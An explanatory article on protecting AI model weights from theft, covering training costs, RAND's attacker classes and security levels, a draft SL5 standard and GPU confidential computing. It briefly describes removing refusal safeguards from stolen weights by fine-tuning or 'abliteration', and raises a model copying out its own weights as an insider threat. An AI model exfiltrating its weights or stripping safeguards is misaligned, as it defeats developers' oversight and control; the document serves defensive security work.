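# Securing AI Model Weights Against Theft: Hardware Protection and API-Only Access Rules

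## What model weights are, and why they are worth stealing and easy to copy

Model weights are the numbers that determine what an artificial intelligence (AI) model does. A developer sets them by training, which for the largest models takes vast numbers of specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting file can be copied in hours by anyone with access to it. Weight security means keeping such copies from getting out. Its tools include encryption, chips that shield data even from the machine's operator, and caps on outgoing data. Developers can also let customers use a model only through an application programming interface (API), which takes in requests and sends back answers without releasing the weights. The US government wrote API-only access into an export rule in January 2025, but never enforced the rule and has since rescinded it.

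### From training to an API

A language model is a long series of arithmetic operations. Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model multiplies those numbers by its weights, adds up the results, passes them through simple functions, and repeats this through many layers. It then outputs a probability for every token that could come next. With two inputs, for example, one step computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the x's are the data and the w's are the weights. Doubling w₁ doubles the influence of the first input. The largest models have a trillion or more weights, which engineers also call parameters.

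The arrangement of the operations (how many layers, what feeds into what) is the model's architecture. An architecture alone does nothing useful, because the weights start out at random values and the outputs are noise. Training changes that. A program feeds real text into the model, compares the predicted probabilities with the token that actually came next, and computes an error L. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

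w_new = w_old − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size and ∂L/∂w measures how much the error changes when the weight w changes. The program repeats this update over trillions of tokens. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on smaller, chosen sets of examples so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. The results of both stages are stored in the same set of numbers.

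Inference means running the finished model, whose weights no longer change, to produce outputs. The machines running it need all the weights in memory, so every data centre that serves a model holds a complete copy. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, but the developer of a closed-weight model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps them to itself or on a trusted cloud and sells access through an API or an app.

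The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the text of the export rule just mentioned, gives the usual reason for guarding the weights more closely than the code or the design: basic architectures and supporting code are often already public, or can be reverse engineered, which may be much easier than training new weights. RAND (2024), the US policy research organisation, adds a practical reason. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorise, and many colleagues need to know it, but few jobs require reading the whole weight file. The weights are therefore both the expensive part and the part that a company has some hope of protecting.

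### What a training run costs

The most detailed public estimate of what it cost to train a recent frontier model (one at or near the best of its time) is for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, put the cost at $490 million. It estimated that the training run used 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips and multiplied that by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. A second calculation, based on the depreciation of purchased chips plus electricity, gave the same median. Both calculations depend on how much computing xAI used, which Epoch inferred from public statements it describes as often vague, so their agreement offers limited reassurance.

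RAND cites costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from the previous generation. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026, and the most expensive run is still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. An older Epoch AI study projected that the largest runs would pass a billion dollars by 2027 if costs kept growing at the same pace. That could still turn out right. The chart covers only some models, and developers rarely publish what a single run costs.

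The final training run is also the smaller part of the cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with roughly a tenth going to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, and models that were never released. Budgets have since grown a lot. Anthropic's stock-market filing shows $8.95 billion of spending on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that at least $5.93 billion of it went to training, research, and the company's own use of its models. By the third quarter, the company was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. These totals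 cover a whole company rather than one model, but they suggest that a figure like $490 million understates the cost of developing a set of frontier weights.

### Copying a terabyte

Now take a model with one trillion parameters and store each one in a single byte, a common level of precision for inference. The file is 10¹² bytes, or one terabyte (TB), small enough for an ordinary portable drive. A network line of one gigabit per second carries it in

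8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds,

which is about 2.2 hours. On a ten-gigabit line the copy takes 13 minutes. At two bytes per parameter, both times double.

By contrast, training Grok 4 used 246 million chip-hours. A single server with eight H100s would take about 3,500 years to do the same work.

The size of a weight file is a poor guide to what the model cost to train. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max also has about a trillion parameters, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, against 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, though it marks both estimates as speculative. At Grok 4's cost per operation, training Qwen3-Max would have cost around $15 million. So a terabyte of weights may have cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, but copying it takes 2.2 hours in either case.

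A thief then has to run the model, which takes only one server. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, so eight of them hold 640 GB, which is too little for the model. Eight of the later H200 chips, at 141 GB each, hold 1,128 GB, which fits the model but leaves little room for the working memory that each conversation needs. The B300 has up to 288 GB, so a server with eight of those can hold more than 2 TB, enough for the weights and many users at once. Such a server is expensive but costs far less than a training run.

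RAND says the size of frontier models helps defenders, since a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice or block than one of a few megabytes. This is true only if the company monitors or limits outgoing data. A two-hour transfer leaves enough time to respond to an alarm, but a company without one could easily miss it.

### What the thief gets, and what stays behind

The most obvious benefit of stealing model weights is being able to use the model without paying the developer or being monitored. According to RAND, someone with stolen weights needs only computing power for inference and the model's architecture, which might be inferred from the structure of the weights. RAND put the cost of inference in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, would cost less than five dollars.

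Much of the protection around a closed model is on the developer's servers. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned and reported the accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that the company could do so partly because Claude runs on a system it oversees. A stolen copy runs on the thief's machines, without accounts the developer can ban or any filters the developer had placed around the model.

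Other safeguards come from fine-tuning and are stored in the weights, so whoever holds the weights can remove them. One way is to fine-tune the model again on examples in which it complies with requests it used to refuse. Another, called abliteration, is to find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and edit the weights so that it no longer arises. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless". He was speaking of models that anyone can download, but the same applies to a closed model once someone else has the file. Removing safeguards also has legitimate uses. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, the company used open-weight models for part of its investigation because the safeguards on closed models had mistaken its reverse engineering for an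 attack.

A rival developer or government laboratory could also train stolen weights further, adapting the model to its own language, weapons research or products at a small fraction of the original cost. This may be the most valuable use for a thief who already employs good engineers.

A thief who has the weights mainly lacks the means to turn the model into a business. One server can run the model for a small group, whereas Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving its customers in the first half of 2026, according to figures in Tom's Hardware. A gang that wanted to sell access to millions of people would need a data centre and would find it hard to advertise a stolen product.

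The thief also gets no updates. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 by April 2026, with 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 among the releases in between. A copy stolen at any point in that series was out of date within months.

The file also does not contain the training data, the training code or the record of which experiments failed. A thief who steals one model's weights gets a good model but only partial clues to how to produce the next one. Estimates by Denain and Wu suggest that laboratories use most of their research computing to gain that missing knowledge.

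### How long the advantage lasts

Stealing a model gives the thief only a temporary advantage if a comparable one will soon be free to download. In May 2026, Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5.1, from November 2025, and GPT-5.2, from December. GPT-5.5 came out three days after Kimi K2.6 and scored 158.2. The margins of error for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 overlap, so the four-month figure is a rough average.

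Open models look worse on particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the institute's findings, reports a lag of about seven months in visual and spatial reasoning (September 2026) and six to seven months in cyber capabilities (October 2026). The cyber lag matters more here because a thief who steals the strongest hacking tool has it half a year before people who wait for a free one, and before defenders have faced the same capability in general use.

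The companies behind open models have also been catching up on modest budgets. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3, the leading open model on Epoch's cyber index, spent $216 million on research computing in the year to mid-2025, according to Denain and Wu. OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much in 2024. Followers save money by learning what worked from publications and rumours, and some train on a closed model's outputs, a practice called distillation. Denain and Wu have data on only three companies, so they are cautious about how far such savings explain the spending patterns they found. Still, a competent follower could develop its own model for less money if it waited some months, so the $5 billion that the leader spent overstates what the stolen file is worth to the follower.

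I would not take this to mean that the weights are hardly worth protecting.

Epoch's lag compares only released models, but developers also train models that they release late or never. A thief inside the network could take one of those and get a head start of more than four months. The lag also depends on a handful of companies continuing to give their best models away, which they could stop doing at any time.

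### Leaks so far

RAND counts one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The first was Meta's LLaMA in March 2023. Meta was giving the weights to researchers who applied, and about a week after Meta announced the model, somebody posted a download link on a public forum. The second, in January 2024, involved a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak after a copy appeared online. The copies seem to have come from people whom the companies or their customers had trusted with access, and neither case involved a break-in. Both companies also published weights voluntarily, so the harm to them was limited.

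A limited search of news coverage up to December 2026 found no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier developer's closed weights. The nearest case concerns Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for other businesses. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes two intrusions. In the first, which Fireworks discovered on 6 October, a criminal group took billing information and secrets that grant access to accounts. In the second, attackers reached the company's development machines through an outside cloud provider and obtained datasets and "other AI-related data". UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg, adds that the attackers in the earlier breach had in some cases reached partially created AI models. Those would be unfinished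 models on a hosting company's systems, not a leading laboratory's flagship, but the case does show criminals reaching model files through a supplier.

Outsiders have also got into accounts at a frontier developer. In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron, working under OpenAI's bug bounty programme, used Claude to break in through the software behind OpenAI's community forum. According to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, they could open the ChatGPT accounts and conversations of some forum users, including OpenAI employees, and could have reached connected apps such as internal email. The operation took less than three days. CBS News reports no access to weights.

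The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer may never notice the theft. An intelligence service that had a frontier model's weights would also have strong reasons to keep that secret.

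## Who might steal weights, by what routes, and the five security levels

Because a successful theft may never become public, we can learn little from known cases about who steals weights or how. Researchers rely mainly on expert judgement instead, and the fullest collection of it is RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and five co-authors. They interviewed 32 experts about what different attackers can do, then worked out what a developer would need to stop each of them. Fourteen of the experts were senior staff at frontier AI companies, including eight in security, and another six were government security specialists. Later work, including a draft standard from 2026, uses the report's five security levels, SL1 to SL5.

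### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attacks by the attacker's resources into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. OC1 is one person with some security training, a few days and $1,000. OC2 is a capable professional hacker with several weeks and $10,000. OC3 is about ten experienced professionals with several months, $1 million and attack infrastructure already in place, such as well-known criminal gangs and industrial spies. OC3 also includes insiders, such as a disgruntled employee or a senior researcher. They have much less money and expertise but already have access, and RAND judges that stopping insiders takes about as much investment as stopping a gang.

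The attackers in the top two classes are mostly states. A standard operation by a leading intelligence service (OC4) takes about 100 people, a year and $10 million. The service has legal cover and can intercept communications. The most capable countries can run more than 100 such operations a year. OC5 covers the few operations those countries care about most, which have 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of anything public.

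A standard state operation's budget of ten million dollars is about a fiftieth of the estimated cost of training Grok 4, so an attempt could be worth the money even if it is unlikely to succeed.

### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

The report groups 38 attack vectors (routes by which an attacker could get closer to the weights) into nine categories. Attackers have used the vast majority of them against real computer systems, though not necessarily against AI companies. The table gives one example from each category with RAND's estimate of how likely it is to work.

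| Category | Example | Amateur (OC1) | Lone professional (OC2) | Gang or insider (OC3) | State, standard (OC4) | State, top priority (OC5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Using a software flaw its maker does not know about (a zero-day) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising credentials | Tricking an employee into giving up a password | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining access control | Exploiting a coding mistake in the login system | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
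| Bypassing the main defences | Finding a second, less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific attacks | Reconstructing a model from its answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Hard-to-reach data and networks | Entering a network with no outside connection (an air gap) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Physical access | Leaving a rigged device in the office | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Supply chain | Compromising a service the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
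| Human intelligence | Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

A score of 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, 3 means 40 to 60 percent, 4 means 60 to 80 percent, and 5 means more than 80 percent.

The percentages are less precise than they look. They are a judgement of roughly where expert opinion centred, made after experts had proposed scores, commented on drafts and debated in workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. They agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but much less about spies, break-ins and what the strongest states can do, so the numbers in the two right-hand columns are the least reliable.

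RAND counts an attack as successful if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even when several more steps remain, so a score of 5 does not mean that the attacker gets the model. RAND also assumes that the victim is an average technology company with ordinary commercial security, so a well-defended laboratory should be harder to attack than the table suggests. The exception is when a route consists of beating a particular defence, such as an air gap, in which case RAND assumes that the victim has that defence.

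On the other hand, each score describes a single attempt by a single attacker. If one attempt has a 20 percent chance and five attackers try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67,

or about two in three. RAND gives further reasons to think the scores may be too low. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and capable states probably have methods that outside experts have not thought of.

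Some routes are realistic only for states. Getting an agent hired scores 1 for feasibility for everyone up to a criminal gang, 3 for a standard state operation and 5 for a top-priority one. An armed break-in scores 1, 2 and 4 for the same groups. But the cheapest routes are open to almost anybody, and a company that closes one still has to close the rest. Good software does not stop a bribed administrator, and a strong vault does not protect a second copy kept elsewhere. In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025) said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, though she expected companies to confine them to data centres.

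### What each level adds

RAND defines each security level by the class of attacker it should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Access controls, multifactor login, regular software updates, some encryption of weights |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, logs of sensitive actions, outside security reviews |
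| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Restricted interfaces to the weights, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, integrity tests of staff, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | A completely isolated network, mathematical verification of key hardware, supervised access for everyone, highly restricted suppliers, eight layers |

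The authors placed most defences at the first level whose attackers score above 1 on the relevant route, so defences against armed break-ins first appear at SL4. They then adjusted the lists with the experts.

SL2 mostly requires applying ordinary security practices properly everywhere. It does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. To reduce that risk, SL3 limits the number of people and programs that can access the weights. Employees run or fine-tune the model through an interface that doesn't let them download it. SL4 no longer relies on software and general-purpose machines at critical points, on the assumption that a state will have a stock of flaws to exploit in them that defenders don't know about.

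This is why the higher security levels rely more on hardware. A physical limit on outgoing data still holds after an intruder has taken over every server behind it. Confidential computing, which keeps weights encrypted in memory while a model runs, can stop even the machine's administrator from reading them. Guarded buildings and shielding against stray radio signals also do not depend on anyone's password staying secret.

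Other measures deal with people, because a chip will accept a valid instruction from an administrator even if someone has bribed her. If two people must approve an action, a briber has to corrupt both, and background checks, monitoring and occasional integrity tests make it harder to find two willing people. RAND's SL4 measures also include vetting investors and others with influence over the company.

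The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. Above that, they disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. They also disagreed sharply about limits on outgoing data. Opinions on SL4 and SL5 ranged from the view that SL3 would suffice against everyone to the view that nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Because the experts disagreed so widely, the upper levels are better read as informed proposals than as tested methods. Confidential computing was one of the few subjects on which nearly all of them agreed, though RAND considered it not yet ready for production in mid-2024.

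### A first draft of an SL5 standard

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out what achieving it would involve. They wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants frontier developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetting programmes. It adds requirements to an existing US government catalogue of security controls.

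The design starts with a network that has no connection to the outside world, although encrypted lines may join its offices and data centres. Inside this network are "weight enclaves", which hold the protected models and the machines that need direct access to them. Each enclave must fit in a single facility. Hardware limits how much data can leave it, so copying out a whole model would take impractically long even if nobody noticed. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run inside, which rules out writing and running code interactively.

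The buildings follow US rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. They have interlocking entry doors and normally no windows, and the rules ban wireless devices, cameras and video conferencing. Eavesdroppers can also recover information from radio signals that computers give off, so racks holding protected models need shielding that weakens those signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

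The chips that run the models have to shut out the host computer, encrypt the traffic between chips, resist tampering and refuse unsigned code. Thiergart and colleagues note that current commercial chips do not meet all of these requirements. Manufacturers have to design such features in before production, so a developer that waits until it needs SL5 to ask for them will be too late.

Staff fall into five sensitivity tiers. Everyone fills in a background form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and people in the top two tiers are also interviewed, as are their references. Staff in the lowest tier are re-screened every 18 months, and those in the highest every 13 months. Only members of the highest tier may enter secure areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be there at all times. Operations on the weights need two approvals, at least one from a top-tier custodian.

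The draft does not estimate how much these measures would reduce productivity, which makes the trade-off hard to assess, but some of the burdens are clear. A researcher who wanted to run an experiment on the weights would have to write the code elsewhere, then wait for it to be tested and signed. Outside technicians would need an escort. No network line may join two enclaves directly, so any transfer between them above the data limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. This may make it infeasible to train one model across distant data centres. To limit these burdens, the draft would allow experiments that do not need direct access to the weights to run in confined environments outside the enclaves, under looser rules.

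The commercial cost could be even larger, because without external connections a developer could not serve a model to customers from this network through an ordinary public API. The proposal accepts this limit because it is meant for a company whose best models work mainly on its own research. RAND's version of SL5 makes an exception for models in production, but RAND says more research is needed to support them at that level. It recommends developing a device similar to a hardware security module, which is a tamper-resistant device that uses encryption keys without revealing them. The new device would run a model without releasing its weights.

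Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether encrypted long-distance lines can withstand attacks by a leading state. They have not set the limits on outgoing data. They are also unsure whether suitable chips will be available in time, whether employee monitoring is feasible under California and Illinois privacy laws, and how much it means when a company certifies its own buildings. The draft requires screening for data that an attacker has designed to corrupt a model, but no one has a reliable way to detect such data.

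### Know-how is harder to lock up

A rival could also try to steal the knowledge needed to build the next model, which securing the weights does not protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's earlier method to the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper. It identifies 44 attack vectors and defines five "insight security levels" for defending against the same five classes of attacker.

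Such knowledge is valuable because it replaces computing power. The researchers cite evidence that, for language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months. Over a year that comes to

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8,

so a developer with the new methods needs about a third of the computing it needed a year earlier.

An important technique may be short enough to explain in a conversation or read off a screen, and it also exists in code, documents and the memories of many employees. A limit on outgoing data that would hold back a terabyte of weights does nothing to protect it. The researchers therefore rely on compartments, in which each person sees only part of the work. The experts they consulted rated spying on people and other non-technical risks as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, including amateurs.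 Employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference are also a major risk.

A company may choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. But it cannot protect its methods while neglecting its weights, because weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them. For methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think levels 1 and 2 would place little burden on a company and level 3 would probably still fit a recognisable corporate structure. They expect levels 4 and 5, which could restrict researchers' travel and communication, to conflict with productivity more sharply than weight security does.

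The possible theft of training methods complicates the case for building SL5 around weights alone. A rival state that obtained the methods would still need chips and data, but it could train its own model without stealing the weights. The methods also become outdated, so the theft would save the state some time rather than give it permanent parity.

### Where developers stand

Outsiders have little evidence for placing a company on the scale. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might have begun on SL4, while some were much further behind. She based this on her contacts with the companies, not an audit, and the estimate is now well over a year old. It is consistent with RAND's finding a year earlier that frontier developers had not yet fully implemented several urgent measures, such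 as moving all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. RAND thought most of these measures would take about a year if a company made them a priority.

Anthropic's published policy set a target close to SL3 at the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside assessment, quotes the company's "ASL-3 Security Standard", which required Anthropic to check whether its measures made it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope included criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own employees. State programmes were in scope only if they used broad, untargeted techniques rather than new methods of attack. Anthropic said it expected to need a higher standard against states later, especially if AI progress accelerated dramatically.

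The passages describe Anthropic's own aims, and the assessment criticises the company for setting no measurable threshold for its security. An outsider could not have told from the wording whether Anthropic had met its standard. Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026, so the passages record what it promised before then.

Security staff from the leading companies helped with the SL5 draft. Its acknowledgements name OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former head of security at Google DeepMind. They also state that the people listed do not necessarily endorse the contents. Their help with the draft does not commit any of the three companies to SL5.

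### Attackers with AI

RAND scored the 38 routes in 2024 and marked seven, including tricking employees and cracking passwords, as ones that could change very rapidly. Finding zero-days was not one of the seven, but AI may already have changed the odds there. RAND gave a lone professional a 20 to 40 percent chance of finding and exploiting a zero-day, and a gang 60 to 80 percent. Thiergart reported that in May 2025 somebody used OpenAI's o3 model to find one in the kernel of Linux, the operating system that much of the internet runs on. She described this as a fairly high bar for a model at the time.

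Three Hacktron researchers used AI to help them break into OpenAI in July 2026. They needed far fewer people and far less time than RAND's middle class of attacker, which has ten professionals and several months. But the researchers were skilled professionals and did not reach any weights, so the break-in is better evidence of how little effort initial access now takes than of the effort a complete theft would require.

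If a single hacker with good AI models can do the work of ten, many more people can mount the kind of attack that SL3 should stop. The standard itself stays the same, because RAND defines its levels by the strength of an attack, but more attempts make a theft more likely. If each independent attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67 percent for five attempts and 89 percent for ten. In a proposal on AI security, the US think tank IFP expects AI models to make attackers with few resources increasingly capable. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about half a year in cyber skills, so such attackers would not have to wait long for a tool that no company can monitor or switch off.

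AI probably helps attackers less with some of the things that set states apart, since it does not provide legal cover for a burglary or the power to tap a national telephone network. Defenders can also use the same models to look for flaws first, and RAND already wants SL4 security teams to be able to find zero-days themselves.

The model could also be the attacker. OpenAI's agents have broken into one outside company, Hugging Face, and a model with access to its own weights could try to copy them out. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as a new kind of insider threat. Many defences against states, including isolation and limits on outgoing data, would help, but version 0.1 contains no measures designed specifically for a model that works against its developer.

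### Whether SL5 is achievable, and soon enough

Past breaches give some support to experts who think that no system can hold off a determined leading state. RAND cites serious breaches at several US intelligence agencies, Google, Microsoft and the Iranian nuclear programme, all of which had invested heavily in security. It also estimates that a top-priority operation has a 60 to 80 percent chance of getting into an air-gapped network.

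An intruder who enters an enclave's network, however, still has to get the whole file past a physical limit, and if that takes months, the defenders have months to notice. Weights should therefore be easier to protect than a short document or a hacking tool, provided that the limit works and no other copy exists. RAND also defines SL5 modestly, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations. One successful theft would therefore not prove the level worthless, but it would also be hard to prove that a company had reached it.

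Time may be the bigger obstacle. RAND suggested in 2024 that the necessary measures might take five years to develop and deploy, and the task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. The draft standard notes that OpenAI expects automated AI researchers by 2028, and it quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in January 2026 that AI might be one or two years from building its next generation autonomously. If those forecasts are roughly right, the models that most need SL5 could exist before the buildings and chips are ready. Thiergart said in 2025 that the effort was probably about three years late.

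She still thought it could succeed, and said that even partial progress would make attacks much more expensive. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to speed up the work. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post addressed to a lab's chief information security officer, argues for starting early because engineers can try a rough version now, complain about the friction and go back to their old tools while somebody improves it. In an emergency, they would have to live with whatever the security team could build quickly.

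The task force proposes that companies build the facilities and order the chips for SL5 now, but adopt the slower working practices only when a model warrants them. That seems more realistic than asking competing laboratories to accept the full burden today. They would still have to spend heavily before knowing when they will need the protection, and then decide to activate it at least six months ahead. Activating SL5 would not recover weights stolen while a company was still at SL2 or SL3.

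## Keeping weights encrypted while they are stored and run

Confidential computing has matured since 2024, when RAND considered it not yet ready for production. Nvidia has extended it to servers with eight linked chips, and outside researchers have measured how much it slows models.

### Why ordinary encryption stops at the chip

Weights need protection while they are stored on a disk, sent across a network, and used by the chips that run the model. Ordinary encryption works well on disks and networks. A program scrambles the file with a secret key, typically 256 random bits long, and a thief who copies the encrypted file without the key would have to search through 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 10⁷⁷ possible keys to recover the weights.

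Encrypted weights must be decrypted before a chip can compute with them. To work out w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the chip needs the real value of w₁. If w₁ is 0.5 and its encrypted form is 7,391, multiplying 7,391 by x₁ gives a meaningless result. On an ordinary server, an administrator can copy the decrypted weights from memory while the chip is using them.

Homomorphic encryption allows computation directly on encrypted numbers. But *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, says it is not yet mature enough for the scale and speed of AI inference. Confidential computing instead uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that can hold unencrypted data without letting the machine's operator read it. Nvidia released the first commercial TEE for GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI,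 with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

### A rented data centre abroad, step by step

An American developer may want to serve its model from a data centre abroad run by a company it does not trust. That company controls the building, the network, the servers' operating system and the hypervisor (software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones). Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how the encryption keys would be sent in such a case. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of what happens inside an H100 by intercepting the traffic between the chip and its drivers.

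Before the operator sees anything, the developer encrypts the weights on its own systems with a data key. It then encrypts the data key with a master key, which never leaves the developer's hardware security module (HSM). A key management service, the software in front of the HSM, accepts or rejects each request. AES-GCM, a common encryption method, can encrypt only about 69 GB at a time, so the developer has to split a terabyte of weights into at least 15 pieces.

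The encrypted file then crosses the network to the operator's disks. The operator can estimate the model's parameter count from the file's size. It can also keep a copy for years in case the key leaks or somebody breaks the encryption.

Next, the operator switches on the server, and the GPU begins a process called secure boot. A small processor in the GPU starts from code that nobody can change after manufacture, and it checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of firmware before running it. Further checks follow as other parts of the chip start up. The operator can try to install altered firmware, but the GPU will not run it without a valid signature.

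The developer's program runs in a confidential virtual machine, which is a TEE on the server's main processor (CPU). Intel's version of this feature is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the operator never gets, so an operator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data.

The GPU has its own TEE, with a firewall that blocks the host machine from the protected part of the GPU's memory and from most of its controls. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading about four million addresses in an H100's control space. Eight percent of the addresses returned a value other than zero or an error when confidential mode was off, and 1,042 (0.02 percent) did when it was on. No public document explains what those 1,042 addresses are for, and the researchers called on Nvidia to say why they must stay readable.

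Attestation is meant to prove to the developer that the remote machine is set up this way. Nvidia burns a unique secret into each GPU during manufacture. The GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a signing key, then signs a report containing 64 records about its firmware and settings. Each record includes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the original changes. The CPU signs a similar report about the virtual machine and the program in it. The operator relays these reports and may be able to read them, but changing them would invalidate the signatures.

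To check the GPU's report, a verification program traces the chip's certificates back to Nvidia and checks Nvidia's servers for any that have been revoked. It then compares the fingerprints in the report with the values Nvidia publishes for genuine firmware. The developer's key service also checks that the program in the virtual machine is the version the developer approved. If any check fails, the service withholds the key. The reports do not show where the machine is or who can enter the room, so the developer needs contracts or inspections for that.

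If everything matches, the developer can release the data key. The CPU's report includes a public key that the virtual machine has just created. The HSM decrypts the data key, and the key service encrypts it again with that public key before sending it. The operator can see the encrypted message but cannot read it, because the matching private key stays inside the virtual machine. Replaying an old but genuine report would not help the operator, who still could not decrypt the reply.

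The virtual machine decrypts the weights, encrypts them again with a key it shares with the GPU, and places them in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory. The GPU fetches them from there and decrypts them in its protected memory. The operator can read the buffer but sees only encrypted data. Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) measured transfer speeds of 3.5 to 10 GB per second by this route on the B200, a newer Nvidia chip. At those speeds, eight B200s loading a one-terabyte model in parallel would each receive 125 GB in 13 to 36 seconds, a minor delay for a model that will then run for days.

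Users can now send questions. In the simpler arrangement, the operator's servers decrypt each question and pass it on, so the operator can read the questions and answers but not the weights. To keep the questions and answers private from the operator, a user's software can check the attestation report itself and encrypt the question so that only the TEE can decrypt it. The TEE encrypts the answer in the same way. The operator can still see who connects, when, roughly how long the messages are and how heavily the machine is being used. Confidential computing also doesn't stop the operator from switching the machine off at any time.

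### What the host can still see

Gu and colleagues examined six routes by which data travels between an H100 and the virtual machine and found several leaks. The drivers encrypt the content of their commands to the GPU but leave the headers readable, so a hostile host could follow which commands are active and perhaps reorder, repeat or drop some. Large memory transfers take measurably longer than small ones, which could reveal their size. The signals that indicate when the GPU has finished erasing its memory are also unprotected. These leaks reveal how the machine is working rather than the weights. The researchers reported all the leaks to Nvidia.

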